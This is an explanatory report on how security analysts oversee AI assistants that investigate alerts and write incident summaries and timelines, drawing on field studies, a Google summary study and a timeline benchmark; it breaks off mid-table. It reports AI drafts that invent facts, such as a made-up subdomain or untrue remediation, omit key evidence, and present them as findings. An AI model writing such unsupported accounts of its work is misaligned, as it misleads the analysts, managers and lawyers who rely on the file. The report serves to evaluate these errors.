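# Human oversight of AI-run security investigations: how analysts check machine-written summaries, timelines and recommendations

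## How a security incident is investigated, and what an AI assistant does in it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and investigates what it finds. Much of the work starts from alerts, which are automatic notices that recorded activity matches a detection rule. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. An incident is one or more related alerts or reports that the team investigates as a single case. Some SOCs now give part of the investigation to an AI assistant, a system built on a large language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to generate text). The assistant queries the security tools, writes up what happened and recommends what to do next. Human oversight of that work means an analyst checks the write-up against the records, decides what to do and is responsible for the decision.

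*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work of a security operations center (SOC) into detection, analysis and response, and its staff into tiers. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, sort incoming alerts and pass the harder ones to tier 2 to investigate further. Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for attackers that detection rules have missed. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the SOC staff surveyed said that alerts from the security software on individual computers trigger a response, 78% named automatic alerts from the central log system, and 77% named reports from users.

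### One alert, worked by hand

On 19 November 2025, a detection rule raised an alert at a university. A machine on its network had made an encrypted connection to an outside address, and the traffic matched the signature of SteamCleanup, a backdoor that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, includes extracts from the case records, with names and internal addresses removed. It also describes how a person handles such a ticket, because researchers on the project had joined the university's SOC as tier 1 analysts.

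The analyst first looks up the outside IP address and the internet domain named in the alert on VirusTotal, a service that collects results from many antivirus and reputation engines. Here, 17 of 95 engines flagged the domain and none flagged the IP address. This result is suspicious but not conclusive.

Next she has to find the machine. The alert contains only the university's public address, which many computers can share. She searches the SIEM (security information and event management system, the central store of logs) for the same connection at the same time to find the internal address. The network assigns internal addresses temporarily, so she then checks the logs of the DHCP service, which assigns them, for the hardware identifier and name of the device that held the address at that time. Finally, she looks up the device's owner in a directory of registered devices.

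Now she can put the events in order. The published records give this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 19:22:11 | The rule first matches the traffic | Alert |
| 19:23:15 | The university's public address connects to the outside address on port 80 | Splunk, a log search tool |
| 19:23:35 | An entry ties the internal address to one Windows device | DHCP log, which has 14:23:35 Eastern time |
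| 19:25:54 | The internal address connects to the outside address on port 443 | Microsoft Sentinel, a SIEM |

An analyst has to read even these four lines carefully. Anyone who overlooks the time zone of the DHCP log will wrongly place the device on the network five hours before the alert. The Splunk and Sentinel entries have no time zone, so the order of events is correct only if both are in UTC. The DHCP entry is also 84 seconds later than the alert. If it records a new lease rather than a renewal, a different device may have held the address when the rule fired. Port 80 normally carries unencrypted web traffic, but the alert was about an encrypted connection on port 443.

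The analyst then decides whether the alert is harmless or shows a real attack. A tier 1 analyst closes a harmless alert and escalates a real one. The response may include containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by isolating the computer from the network or disabling its owner's account. Finally, the analyst writes up the case in the ticket and attaches the evidence.

Little of this work is hard, but it is slow. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a 14-month field study of a university SOC, found that analysts spend much of a shift copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into the next and waiting. Judging whether an intrusion is real takes a small fraction of the time.

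### The same alert, run by an assistant

Each lookup in that chain depends on the result of the previous one, so a fixed script handles the chain badly, while a language model connected to tools handles it fairly well. Both groups of researchers used a looping design called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model receives the ticket and a standing set of instructions called the system prompt. It writes a short passage about what information is still missing, then a request to one of its tools. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model writes a report instead of another request.

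In the November case the model was gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for anyone to run, and the researchers ran it on the SOC's own premises so that no sensitive data left the network. The assistant made five queries:

1. It searched Splunk for traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the domain and the outside address in VirusTotal.
3. It searched Microsoft Sentinel for the internal address.
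4. It searched the DHCP log for the device.
5. It looked up the device's owner in Azure AD, Microsoft's directory of users and devices.

Then it drafted the report. In a summary of a few sentences, it wrote that a named internal computer had contacted the outside address on 19 November, that the domain was a "confirmed" control server for SteamCleanup, and that repeated encrypted sessions pointed to malware contacting its control server. It then gave the query results as evidence, judged the computer "likely compromised", and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain and address.

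Banstola and colleagues present this run as a success. The assistant made the right lookups in a sensible order, but its conclusions are less well supported. "Confirmed" rests on 17 of 95 engines and the alert's own signature. None of the five queries covered what was running on the computer, so "likely compromised" is an inference from network traffic. The paper does not report what anyone later found on the machine. An analyst could reasonably accept the verdict and still want one more query before cutting someone off the network.

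The researchers also timed the work on eight tickets, processing each once by hand and once with the assistant and alternating which came first. A ticket took 9 to 18 minutes by hand and 5 to 15 with the assistant. They reported an average saving of about 40%, but their published times add up to a saving of 36%. The saving depended heavily on the order. The assisted pass took 56% less time than the manual pass on the four tickets done by hand first, but only 4% less on the four done with the assistant first. Having already seen a ticket seems to have saved about as much time as the assistant did. The test can't establish how much time an assistant saves, because it covered only eight tickets and the people who built the tool did the timing. Some saving is plausible, though, since much of the manual work is copying and waiting.

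An assistant's abilities depend more on its tools than on its model. In the later field study, Banstola and colleagues gave the model a fixed list of functions, used software to check the form of every request, and made every function read-only. The assistant could retrieve a ticket or search a log but could not disable an account, so a run that went wrong wasted an investigation but did not alter any systems. The analyst still closed the ticket and remained responsible for it, even if the assistant had supplied wrong information.

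### Who relies on the write-up

The first person to read a case file is often the analyst on the next shift, or the tier 2 analyst who takes over an escalated case. At the university that Banstola and colleagues describe, managers are the first to review incident reports. Larger incidents have more readers. Crowley lists outside lawyers, cyber insurers, forensic firms and public communications teams among those an organisation may have to bring in. Auditors may later read closed tickets to check whether the SOC followed its procedures. Where the law requires an organisation to report a breach, the regulator receives an account that draws on the same file.

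Many of these people work from the write-up and never open the logs, so a mistake in it spreads. Suppose that in the November case the DHCP entry belonged to the wrong device. The SOC would isolate a healthy computer while the infected one stayed online. The ticket would name the wrong owner, and so would any report that a manager or lawyer based on it. When the infected machine set off another alert, the next analyst would find a closed case in which a colleague had apparently dealt with the problem.

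People have always made mistakes in tickets, but an assistant works faster, and its prose looks equally finished whether or not the evidence is good. It may also create a feedback loop. Banstola and colleagues plan a version that learns from past tickets, so a wrong ticket could affect later investigations.

### Two forms of oversight and two kinds of error

Organisations can put a person in charge of an assistant in two ways. With approval, the assistant prepares a step, such as isolating a suspect computer, but an analyst must agree before it happens. With supervision, the assistant acts on its own while an analyst watches and can stop or undo the action. Vendors call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". If the analyst is busy, the computer stays online under approval, whereas under supervision the assistant takes it offline even if that is the wrong decision.

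Some organisations exercise less control than either term suggests. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, published a 2026 poll about AI in general, not about SOCs. In it, 26% of respondents said people review selected decisions or patterns after the AI has acted. Another 11% said people step in only when something alerts them to a possible problem, and 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions.

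Both arrangements depend on an analyst who is willing to disagree with the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Crowley's expert opinion, which is not a measured result, is that an analyst who trusts a bad tool is a bigger risk than the tool. Crowley also worries about confident-sounding, well-formatted output that nobody on the team has the expertise to challenge.

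An unsupported claim is a statement in the write-up that no record in the case backs up. In an example from the field study, an alert concerned a pattern of domain names, and the assistant's draft named a specific subdomain that fitted the pattern. The model had made up the subdomain, which appeared neither in the alert nor in any query result. The draft presented it in the same way as a real finding, and the analyst discovered that it was invented only by asking where the name had come from.

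An omission is a relevant event or fact that the write-up leaves out. In another ticket from the workshop paper, the alert was for a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The assistant's draft cited the matching signature and the VirusTotal detections, called the alert malicious, and recommended isolating the web server and blocking the outside address. It left out the content of the request. When the analyst told the assistant to check the traffic, the request turned out to be for an ordinary picture whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", text that resembled a database command. The assistant then changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

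The system prompt in the paper's appendix already instructs the model to inspect web requests and not to rely too much on VirusTotal. That prompt may not be the version used for this ticket, because it leaves the internal lookups to the analyst, but the assistant ran them itself in the November case. If it was, the instruction was not enough.

Omissions are harder to catch than false claims because they give the analyst no suspicious statement to check against the records. In the SQL injection draft, the cited signature match and detections were real, but the verdict was wrong because the draft left out a relevant fact.

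### How many SOCs use an assistant in late 2026

AI of some kind is now common in SOCs. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026), the survey behind Crowley's figures, is the closest there is to an independent count, though SANS is a training company and the survey had sponsors. Of its 444 respondents, 79% use AI or machine learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The question covers every sort of machine learning, including kinds much older than language models, so 79% is better read as an upper limit on the use of AI assistants.

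Estimates of how widely organizations use AI assistants that run a whole investigation vary greatly, and most reach the public through companies that sell such assistants. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* relays a June 2026 estimate by the research firm Gartner that AI features inside existing security products have reached 20% to 50% of their market, while stand-alone systems that work across products have reached only 1% to 5%. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports that 39% of respondents to Dropzone AI's own survey use AI for autonomous investigations, but it doesn't give the sample size. The survey and Gartner's estimate probably count different things, since a respondent can call a feature of an existing product autonomous, and Gartner warns buyers that vendors stretch the word "agent". Gartner's 1% to 5% seems the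 safer guide to how many SOCs run a system like the one in the November case.

The SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, a survey of roughly 200 SOCs, found that the use of what it classes as AI agents rose by 118% in a year, according to an article by the vendor Conifers in The Hacker News (2026). Only about 10% of respondents said that AI of any kind had given them excellent value, and about 19% reported good value. *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, summarises a separate SANS survey on AI in cybersecurity in which two-thirds of respondents said that AI guidance had misled them at least once.

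## Errors in AI-written incident summaries, before and after an analyst edits them

Writing the report is one of the jobs SOC staff are most willing to give to a language model. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most of them valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident. A model can still get facts wrong in a summary, even though they should already be in the ticket by the time anyone writes one. In a study at Google, a model that had the whole ticket got many of the facts wrong.

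### Human and AI summaries side by side

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, worked with 18 Google security analysts, 12 of whom had at least ten years' experience. The researchers, most of whom also worked at Google, picked 50 real incidents, ten for each of five common types. They chose incidents from 2022 and 2023 because language models were unlikely to have played any part in investigations that old. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, everything in each ticket except the final summary and asked it for a new summary of two or three sentences. Analysts had already investigated the incidents and written down what they found, so the model did no investigating of its own.

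Fifteen of the analysts read the tickets and chose between the original human summary and the AI summary, labeled A and B in random order. Over 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary 128 times (61%) and the AI summary 83 times (39%). The researchers then sorted the analysts' explanations for their choices. In 73 comparisons (35%), the analyst said the AI summary left out something important, and in 89 (42%), the analyst said it contained a factual error.

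| Incident type | Comparisons | Preferred the human summary | Omission in the AI summary | Factual error in the AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on an employee's device | 42 | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Intrusion into a cloud machine | 43 | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Exposed password or key | 42 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Hidden cryptocurrency mining | 43 | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Phishing | 41 | 49% | 24% | 34% |
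| All | 211 | 61% | 35% | 42% |

These are percentages of comparisons, not of summaries. Each AI summary went to about four analysts, so a single bad one could be counted four times. The figures also depend on what analysts noticed and chose to mention. They spent a median of 3 minutes 23 seconds on each incident, including the time to read the ticket and both summaries. The researchers who sorted the explanations could not see the tickets, so they could not add errors that the analysts had missed.

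Omissions were most common in malware cases, where analysts found one in 26 of the 42 comparisons. The prompt may explain part of this. Google's incident team had written it for a junior colleague and told the model to avoid technical words, code and dates, but a malware case is mostly technical detail, such as which files ran and how the program survived a restart. Kramer and colleagues tried only this prompt, so nobody knows how many of the omissions a longer, more technical format would have prevented. The differences in factual errors between incident types could be due to chance.

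The human summaries beat the AI ones mainly on accuracy, which analysts faulted 89 times in the AI summaries and 9 times in the human ones. Omissions alone would not have put the human authors ahead. In 87 comparisons (41%), analysts praised the AI summary for including relevant details, and in many of these the human summary lacked them. One human author left out that the attacker got in over a remote desktop connection and created several accounts.

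### What the model got wrong

The prompt ended with an instruction to stick to facts and make no assumptions. The analysts' comments show how the model failed to follow it:

| Kind of error | In the AI summary | What the analyst objected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | Wording implied that something blocked the malware before it could run | The first stage ran, and only the second was blocked |
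| Wrong name | An identifier appeared as the name of the malware | It was the team's codename for the incident |
| Wrong person | A support engineer told the user to change their credentials | The security analyst had recommended this to the support engineer |
| Invented remediation | The team was working with the manufacturer | This was untrue |
| Guessed cause | A stated route by which a key had leaked | The route was a guess |
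| Inflated severity | Wording implied that the machine ran a machine-learning model | The machine was less critical than that |
| Wrong reason for closing | The ticket closed because no action was needed | It closed for lack of supporting data |

The first error could do the most damage. A manager who believes that the malware never ran has no reason to ask what its first stage did to the computer. The wrong reason for closing is nearly as bad, because "no action needed" implies that the question was settled, when it was left open for lack of data. The mistaken name could also waste time, since a colleague who searches public threat reports for an internal codename will find nothing useful.

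The model invented remediation in another summary too, writing that the owner of a project was working to improve security when the ticket contained nothing of the kind. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it required the summary to answer a list of questions, including what people had done or were doing to resolve the incident, even if the ticket held no answer. Google had already reported an extreme form of the problem in a 2024 post on its security blog. When a ticket contained very little text, the model made up most of the summary. Google's engineers then switched the feature off for any ticket shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

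These errors take different amounts of work to catch. An analyst can check who recommended the password change by finding one comment in the ticket. To confirm that nobody contacted the manufacturer, she has to read the whole ticket. She also needs local knowledge to recognize a codename, because an outsider can't identify one from the word alone.

Analysts also need a full reading to find omissions. In a case about an exposed key, the model left out that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using it, which is probably the first thing a lawyer would want to know. Other AI summaries did not say what was on a compromised machine or what steps analysts had taken to get affected machines updated.

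A write-up can also give a conclusion without the reasons for it. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes SOC reports that researchers deliberately made defective by removing the reasoning but keeping the verdict. One report covered the device and its vulnerabilities and concluded that the alert was not a problem, but did not explain why the alert had fired. Kramer and colleagues had no separate category for this fault, and a summary of two or three sentences has little room for reasons anyway.

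Human authors made some of the same mistakes, but far less often. One wrote that an attacker had compromised a whole cluster when only one virtual machine had been compromised. Another human-written summary contained so many apparently invented details that the analyst who read it seems to have thought the model wrote it.

### What analysts changed in the drafts

In the second experiment, 15 analysts each received up to ten tickets that they had not seen in the first. They had to write a complete, correct and concise summary of each ticket, starting from an AI draft for some and a blank space for the rest. They produced 75 edited drafts and 67 summaries written from scratch.

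In one example printed by Kramer and colleagues, the model's draft said that someone had targeted a cloud project, that the investigation found the project compromised, and that this led to the shutdown and deletion of the affected machine. The analyst narrowed the compromise to one virtual machine and added that it was running malware called Wannacrypt. She also added that the attacker probably got in through a weak password on an administrator account exposed via remote desktop. Little in the draft was plainly false, but it didn't explain how the attacker got in or how to prevent a repeat.

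The median edit changed 27% of the draft, measured by characters added, removed or replaced. Analysts reported correcting factual errors in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%), and in 33 of those they rated the corrections as more than "a little". They added detail to 54 drafts (72%). The 59% is higher than the 42% from the first experiment, possibly because the researchers now asked about factual errors directly, or because people read a text more closely when they have to finish it themselves.

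Some drafts contained several errors. The one that gave the wrong reason for closing the incident also described contractors as employees and said the team had identified one of the two people involved, when it had identified neither. Analysts changed less than 1% of the text in about a quarter of the drafts. Those drafts may have been good, or the analysts may not have checked them carefully. It is unclear which, because nobody checked the finished summaries for errors.

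Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch. The saving is not statistically significant, because with a sample this small, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in five even if the drafts made no difference. The times also include reading an unfamiliar ticket, which may have hidden a real saving in writing time. However, the analysts rated editing as easier than writing from scratch for 36 drafts and harder for 13.

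Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey afterwards, 7 preferred to work from a draft and 5 preferred to write alone. The main complaint was the effort of checking facts. One analyst found that when the model makes things up, fixing the draft takes longer than writing a new one. Another would use a draft if it "reads fairly accurate" and otherwise start again. This rule is risky because nearly every error in the table above reads well.

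### Edited drafts against the original summaries

Kramer and colleagues then asked two analysts who had taken no part in the earlier experiments to compare the 75 edited drafts with the summaries coworkers had written at the time of the incidents, giving 150 judgements. The analysts preferred the edited draft in 116 (77%) and the original in 17 (11%), and rated the two about equal in the other 17. The drafts' weakness on malware disappeared, with edited drafts preferred in 27 of 34 malware comparisons, compared with 9 of 42 for unedited drafts.

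This is good evidence that an experienced analyst can turn a poor draft into a summary that colleagues like, but much weaker evidence that the summary is accurate. The two judges chose the summary they thought better, and nobody counted the model's errors remaining in the edited drafts. The judges could easily have preferred a fuller summary with one invented step to a thin one with no invented steps. The edited drafts were also longer, at a median of 345 characters against 264 for the human summaries, so they had more room for both useful detail and mistakes.

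The originals were also at a disadvantage because they were written during live work, perhaps with the next alert waiting, while the editors were paid volunteers with a closed ticket and a single task. Part of the improvement may come from a second look by a skilled person rather than from the model. The same volunteers wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions, which would have allowed a fairer test, but the researchers report no comparison between those and the edited drafts. The 77% therefore can't be used to measure how much the AI draft contributed.

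The editors were less impressed than the judges. In the survey, 5 thought they wrote better summaries when starting from a draft, 5 thought they wrote better ones alone, and 3 saw no difference. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the editors may have worried about errors that are rarer or milder in practice. But the editors had just corrected the drafts themselves, so they may have been right to worry. The researchers accept that a tired analyst will let some errors through, and propose that colleagues regularly recheck a sample of finished summaries.

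The five incident types cover about half of what one unusually well-staffed team investigates, so other SOCs may see different error rates. The researchers also list as a limitation that their analysts wrote about cases they had not worked on. This may make the experiment more realistic for SOCs where an assistant runs the queries, as in the November case at the university, because their analysts also come to the write-up without having done the investigation. But such an assistant has a harder task than Gemini had, because it works from raw query results instead of a colleague's notes, and it can make further errors, such as putting events in the wrong order.

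### Earlier claims and newer tests

Early vendor figures were more favorable. In the 2024 post, Google reported that AI drafts cut the time needed to write a summary by 51%, based on a sample of 300. In a blind comparison, security staff also rated 50 AI summaries 10% higher than 50 human ones, and according to the post the AI summaries covered all the key points. Google's tool used tagged ticket text and two sample summaries in the prompt, as the later study did, so Kramer's team probably tested a closely related tool.

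The two results on time are hard to compare. In 2024 Google said a thorough summary took nearly an hour to write, while the analysts in the later study needed a median of about three minutes to read a ticket and write a few sentences. Google required a person to review every draft, but did not say whether its 51% time saving accounts for that review. If it doesn't, the true saving was smaller.

In Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) asked 147 security professionals to write up a simulated attack and gave a random half of them Microsoft's AI assistant. Summaries written with the assistant contained an average of 6.95 of 15 key facts, against 4.67 without it, and took 46% less time after an adjustment for quality. The researchers used a language model to mark the summaries but did not ask it to look for unsupported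 claims, so the scores measured completeness without penalizing invented details, which analysts at Google found ten times as often in AI summaries as in human ones.

The same trial gives a reason to distrust self-reported time savings. In a parallel run with 149 novices, those who had the assistant believed it had saved them 38 minutes on average. Novices without it took only 5 minutes longer, although Edelman and colleagues note that many of them had given up.

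No one seems to have repeated the Google study with a newer model. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already old when the paper came out. Current models probably make fewer of these errors, but how many fewer is unknown, and the more recent tests each cover only part of the question.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, described in 2026 how its incident response team wrote an experimental report with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model it had tried by late 2025. The report covered a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a fictitious attack. Three reviewers praised the report without knowing that a model had written most of it, and the team predicted that using a model would halve drafting time. But the team had chosen this kind of report partly because its author can check it at a glance. The team considered forensic reports much harder to verify by hand because they are full of timestamps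 and file paths.

They also found an error that the Google study could not have revealed. When they worked on several reports in one session, material from one turned up in another, even after they had deleted the first report's notes. In a SOC, this would put facts from one incident into another's file. Their remedy was to start a new session for each prompt. Another prompt, for proofreading finished reports, succeeded less than half the time and gave different results on the same text, which suggests that a second pass by the model may not replace a human check.

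In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) counted unsupported claims in reports that Llama 2, a freely available model from 2023, wrote about simulated attacks. They used software to match each claim against a structured record of the evidence. With ordinary prompting, 32% of the claims had no match. The share fell to 8% when the researchers supplied the evidence in fixed fields, instructed the model to keep to it, and had the software filter the reports. The filter rejected any report in which fewer than 80% of the claims matched, so a report could still pass with one claim in five unsupported.

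Reducing invented events can increase omissions. In an analysis of 200 reports, Phan and colleagues also looked at reports that software had filled in from a fixed template. These had a low rate of invented events (5.2%) but a high rate of missing key evidence (22.5%). The exact figures may be unreliable, because on the paper's main measure 28% of the claims in the template reports were unsupported, which is hard to reconcile with 5.2%. The researchers also counted a claim as supported if it matched the output of their own detection system, which may be wrong, and no analyst read the reports.

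Evidence from live work covers how often analysts use AI-written text. In the field study at the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts reused the assistant's output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases. The analysts evidently found the text useful, but reuse doesn't show that it was correct, because they could have reused errors just as easily.

### Writing as a check on the investigation

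In the Google study by Kramer and colleagues, an analyst called P3 objected to AI-written summaries because P3 considers writing the summary the last step of the investigation. Writing it forces P3 to step back from the details and check whether the investigation answered the original questions, whether each lead was followed far enough, and whether the whole story makes sense. It also helps P3 remember the case when someone asks about it months later. If P3 is right, an analyst who accepts an AI-written draft skips this final review of her own work, even if the draft has no errors.

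Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), a blog post about failures in software systems, makes a similar case. The blogger doesn't object to using a model to gather the material, but worries about having it write the prose. People who explain events in their own words have to confront any mismatch between the explanation and the evidence, but they can accept a plausible account from a model without checking it. A wrong report also has no obvious test, unlike broken code, which fails its tests, or a wrong diagnosis, which leaves the system broken. Someone who uses a model to save effort on writing is also unlikely to spend much effort on checking.

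Both arguments rest on experience, and the Google results only partly support them. The people who wrote the original summaries by hand rarely got a fact wrong, as P3 would expect. But they often left out details that the model included from the same ticket, so writing by hand does not guarantee a thorough review. The main benefit P3 describes is discovering, while there is still time, that a lead was unproductive or a question has no answer. Kramer and colleagues could not have measured that, because every ticket in their study was already closed.

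An analyst could keep some of this benefit by writing two or three sentences of her own before opening the assistant's draft, then comparing the two. Any difference would give her a specific point to check in the records. The analysts at Google took about three minutes to write a summary of that length, including reading the ticket, so this step would add little time. Nobody has tested whether it would catch more errors.

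## Errors in timelines that an assistant builds from raw logs

The model in the Google study worked from an analyst's notes, but an assistant that builds a timeline from raw logs must first find the records that the attack left. It must then group them into steps (a single login can leave traces in several logs), put the steps in order and cite the records that support each one. Early mistakes carry forward, because the assistant can't order or cite a step that it never found.

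The relevant records are hard to find among so many others. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on their own machines and kept the logs. In one three-minute recording, a Windows machine produced 1.78 million log lines. They used software to reduce these to 3,189 lines, each giving a program, what it did and what it acted on. They wanted the model to find just one event in that recording.

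### How to score a timeline

A test that marks only the finished timeline can't show which part of the job went wrong. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DiagChain*, a test published in August, therefore use five measures. An invented case shows how they work. An attacker gets into an employee's mailbox in five steps:

- A: A phishing email arrives.
- B: The employee types her password into a fake login page.
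- C: The attacker signs in as her.
- D: The attacker creates a rule that forwards her mail.
- E: The attacker downloads files from a shared drive.

Each step left two records. The assistant sees all eight records for A to D but never finds E. Its timeline lists the steps in the order A, C, B, D and cites both records for A and B, but only one each for C and D.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
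|---|---|---|
| Retrieval coverage | Share of true steps for which the assistant saw at least one supporting record | 4 of 5, or 0.80 |
| Grouping | How closely the assistant's division of records into steps matches the true division | 0.67 for the records of B and C, if it had merged those steps |
| Ordering | Share of pairs of matched steps that are in the right order | 5 of 6, or 0.83 |
| Grounding | How closely the records cited for each matched step agree with its true records | 0.83 |
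| Attribution gap | Share of the relevant records it saw that it did not cite anywhere (lower is better) | 2 of 8, or 0.25 |

Four steps form six pairs, and only the pair B and C is in the wrong order. A step's grounding score is twice the number of correct citations, divided by the sum of the number of records cited and the number of true records. A and B each score 1, and C and D each score 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, so the average is 0.83.

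Grouping combines two measures for each record. The first is the share of records in its step that belong with it, and the second is the share of records belonging with it that the step includes. If the assistant had merged B and C into one step of four records, these shares would be 0.5 and 1. Their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower number, is 0.67.

The timeline scores 0.83 for ordering, but this swap would still mislead a reader. In the assistant's version, the attacker signs in before the employee gives her password away. A reader would conclude that the attacker already had the password and might spend hours looking for an earlier leak. None of the five measures reflects how much damage an error could do.

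### How many steps the models got right

Liu's team, at Tsinghua University and the train manufacturer CRRC, started from 23 attacks in three public collections. Thirteen were on Linux machines, eight were incidents recorded as alerts from business and cloud systems, and two were days of Windows events from a simulated intrusion. The team made three versions of each. The clean version has only the records of the attack, the noisy version adds some background activity, and the raw version uses a wider stretch of the original logs. The resulting 69 scenarios have 849 steps, which are 283 different steps each counted three times.

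The assistant receives a short brief and has up to 15 turns. In each turn it can search for records, inspect one, check the order of events or submit its timeline. A search returns up to 32 records, including keyword matches, records that mention the same machine or account as a match, and the entries just before and after a match in the same log. The assistant revises a draft timeline as it goes. While turns remain, software rejects a submitted timeline if any step doesn't cite a record the assistant has seen.

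Liu and colleagues count a step as correct if the assistant saw at least one of the step's records, cited every one of them that it saw, and placed the step correctly relative to every other matched step. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 336 of the 849 steps right, or 39.6%. Liu and colleagues tested five models but report six, because they count GLM-5.2 with and without extended reasoning separately.

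For each step that failed, the researchers recorded only the first check it failed:

| Model | Not found | Found but unused | Partly cited | Misordered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 6% | 9% | 31% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2, extended reasoning | 17% | 10% | 5% | 41% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 2% | 4% | 36% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28% | 12% | 8% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 22% | 39% | 9% | 13% | 16% |
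| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 44% | 7% | 18% | 12% |

In the mailbox case, only step A would count as correct. The assistant missed E, only partly cited C and D, and put B and C in the wrong place. It would get 20% of the steps right even though its coverage and ordering scores were both at least 0.80.

The scoring behind the 39.6% is therefore strict, especially for long attacks. If an assistant orders a 27-step attack perfectly except for putting the last step first, it has 325 of 351 pairs in the right order, or 0.93. But all 27 steps count as misordered because each is in at least one wrong pair. Long attacks also dominate the total, since five of the 23 attacks supply 68% of the steps, and one of those five has 68 steps. GPT-5.5 got 61% of the steps right in attacks of 6 to 15 steps but only 32% in longer ones.

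The model did worse on the shortest attacks (43%) than on the medium ones, mainly because it cited only some of the records it had seen. This may be partly because its instructions were to prefer one main record and at most two supporting ones for each step, while the scoring required it to cite all the relevant records it had seen. An analyst probably wouldn't mind if a timeline left out a fourth record of the same login.

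In other ways the score is lenient. The evaluator compares only record numbers, not the assistant's descriptions of them. In one case, the reference described a step as financial fraud by email, while GPT-5.5 described it as the creation of a rule to hide emails. The step passed because both cited the same record. Extra steps don't lower the percentage either. For one attack with two reference steps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted 48 steps. Some of the extra steps may have been real, since the researchers did not label every suspicious record, but an analyst would have had to check them all.

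The references had only a light check. One author compared all 849 steps with the source records and corrected none, and nobody repeated the check independently. Each model ran only once on each scenario, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers did not test any model released after GPT-5.5.

Because the attacks are public, they might have been in the models' training data. To test whether this explained the results, Liu and colleagues gave five models a brief description of 15 attacks but no records. Some of these models were older or smaller than those in the main test. Four returned nothing. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote something for four of the attacks, but none of it matched the reference. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the main results.

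### Why stronger models fail later

Qwen-3-32b and Llama 4 Scout lost about four steps in ten because they left out evidence they had already retrieved. Llama 4 Scout reduced the 68-step attack to three steps in all three versions. GPT-5.5 used much more of the evidence it retrieved, so more of its steps reached the ordering check, where they could fail.

The researchers describe this as the bottleneck moving from using evidence to ordering it. Of the steps that reached the ordering check, GPT-5.5 misordered 44%, Qwen-3-32b 45% and Llama 4 Scout 61%, so stronger models are not worse at ordering. Even this comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because a timeline with three steps offers few chances to misplace one.

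Noisy logs had a similar effect. GPT-5.5 missed 8% of the steps in the clean logs and 23% in the raw ones. But the share of steps it put in the wrong order fell from 40% to 24%, so the share it got right barely changed, from 38% to 39%. An organisation that tracked only the share of correct steps would not notice that its assistant was missing more events.

Averaged over the scenarios, GPT-5.5 retrieved 84.5% of the relevant records but cited only 61.9% in its timeline steps. It left out about a quarter of the relevant records it retrieved, though some of these will be duplicates it was instructed to omit. GLM-5.2 retrieved far fewer (67.1%) but cited nearly as many (59.8%). An analyst is more likely to spot an omission if the assistant retrieved the record, because the record is then in the query log, whereas nothing in the case file points to a record that was never retrieved.

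Liu and colleagues describe one ordering error in detail. GPT-5.5 found all nine alerts in an incident with its first search and submitted them as a timeline in its second turn, citing every record. The reference order was a malicious email, a click on its link, two suspicious sign-ins and then a password spray, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts. GPT-5.5 put the password spray before the sign-ins. It ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of alerts correctly, but three of the nine alerts counted as misordered. It had 13 turns left and did not use any of them to check the order.

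The researchers don't say why the model moved the password spray. Attackers usually guess passwords before they sign in, so the model may have arranged the alerts to fit a typical attack instead of following the recorded times. Its order might even be closer to what happened, because the reference follows the order of the alerts, and a security tool can raise an alert long after the activity that caused it. An analyst can't tell from the timeline which order is right unless each time is labeled as that of the activity or of the alert.

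Ordinary software could probably prevent some of these errors by sorting the records by time, as long as the logs' clocks and time zones agree. The test system's search sorted records within each log but not across logs, and its final check never moved a step in the timeline.

### Memory, checks and bigger budgets

The scores so far come from an assistant that had help from the software around it. To measure how much that software helped, the researchers ran GLM-5.2 on 12 scenarios with search alone, then with the whole system. The whole system adds a structured draft timeline that the assistant updates each turn, notes on the machines and accounts it has seen, separate actions for searching and for checking the order of events, and the software's checks on citations.

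| Measure | Search only | With memory and checks |
|---|---|---|
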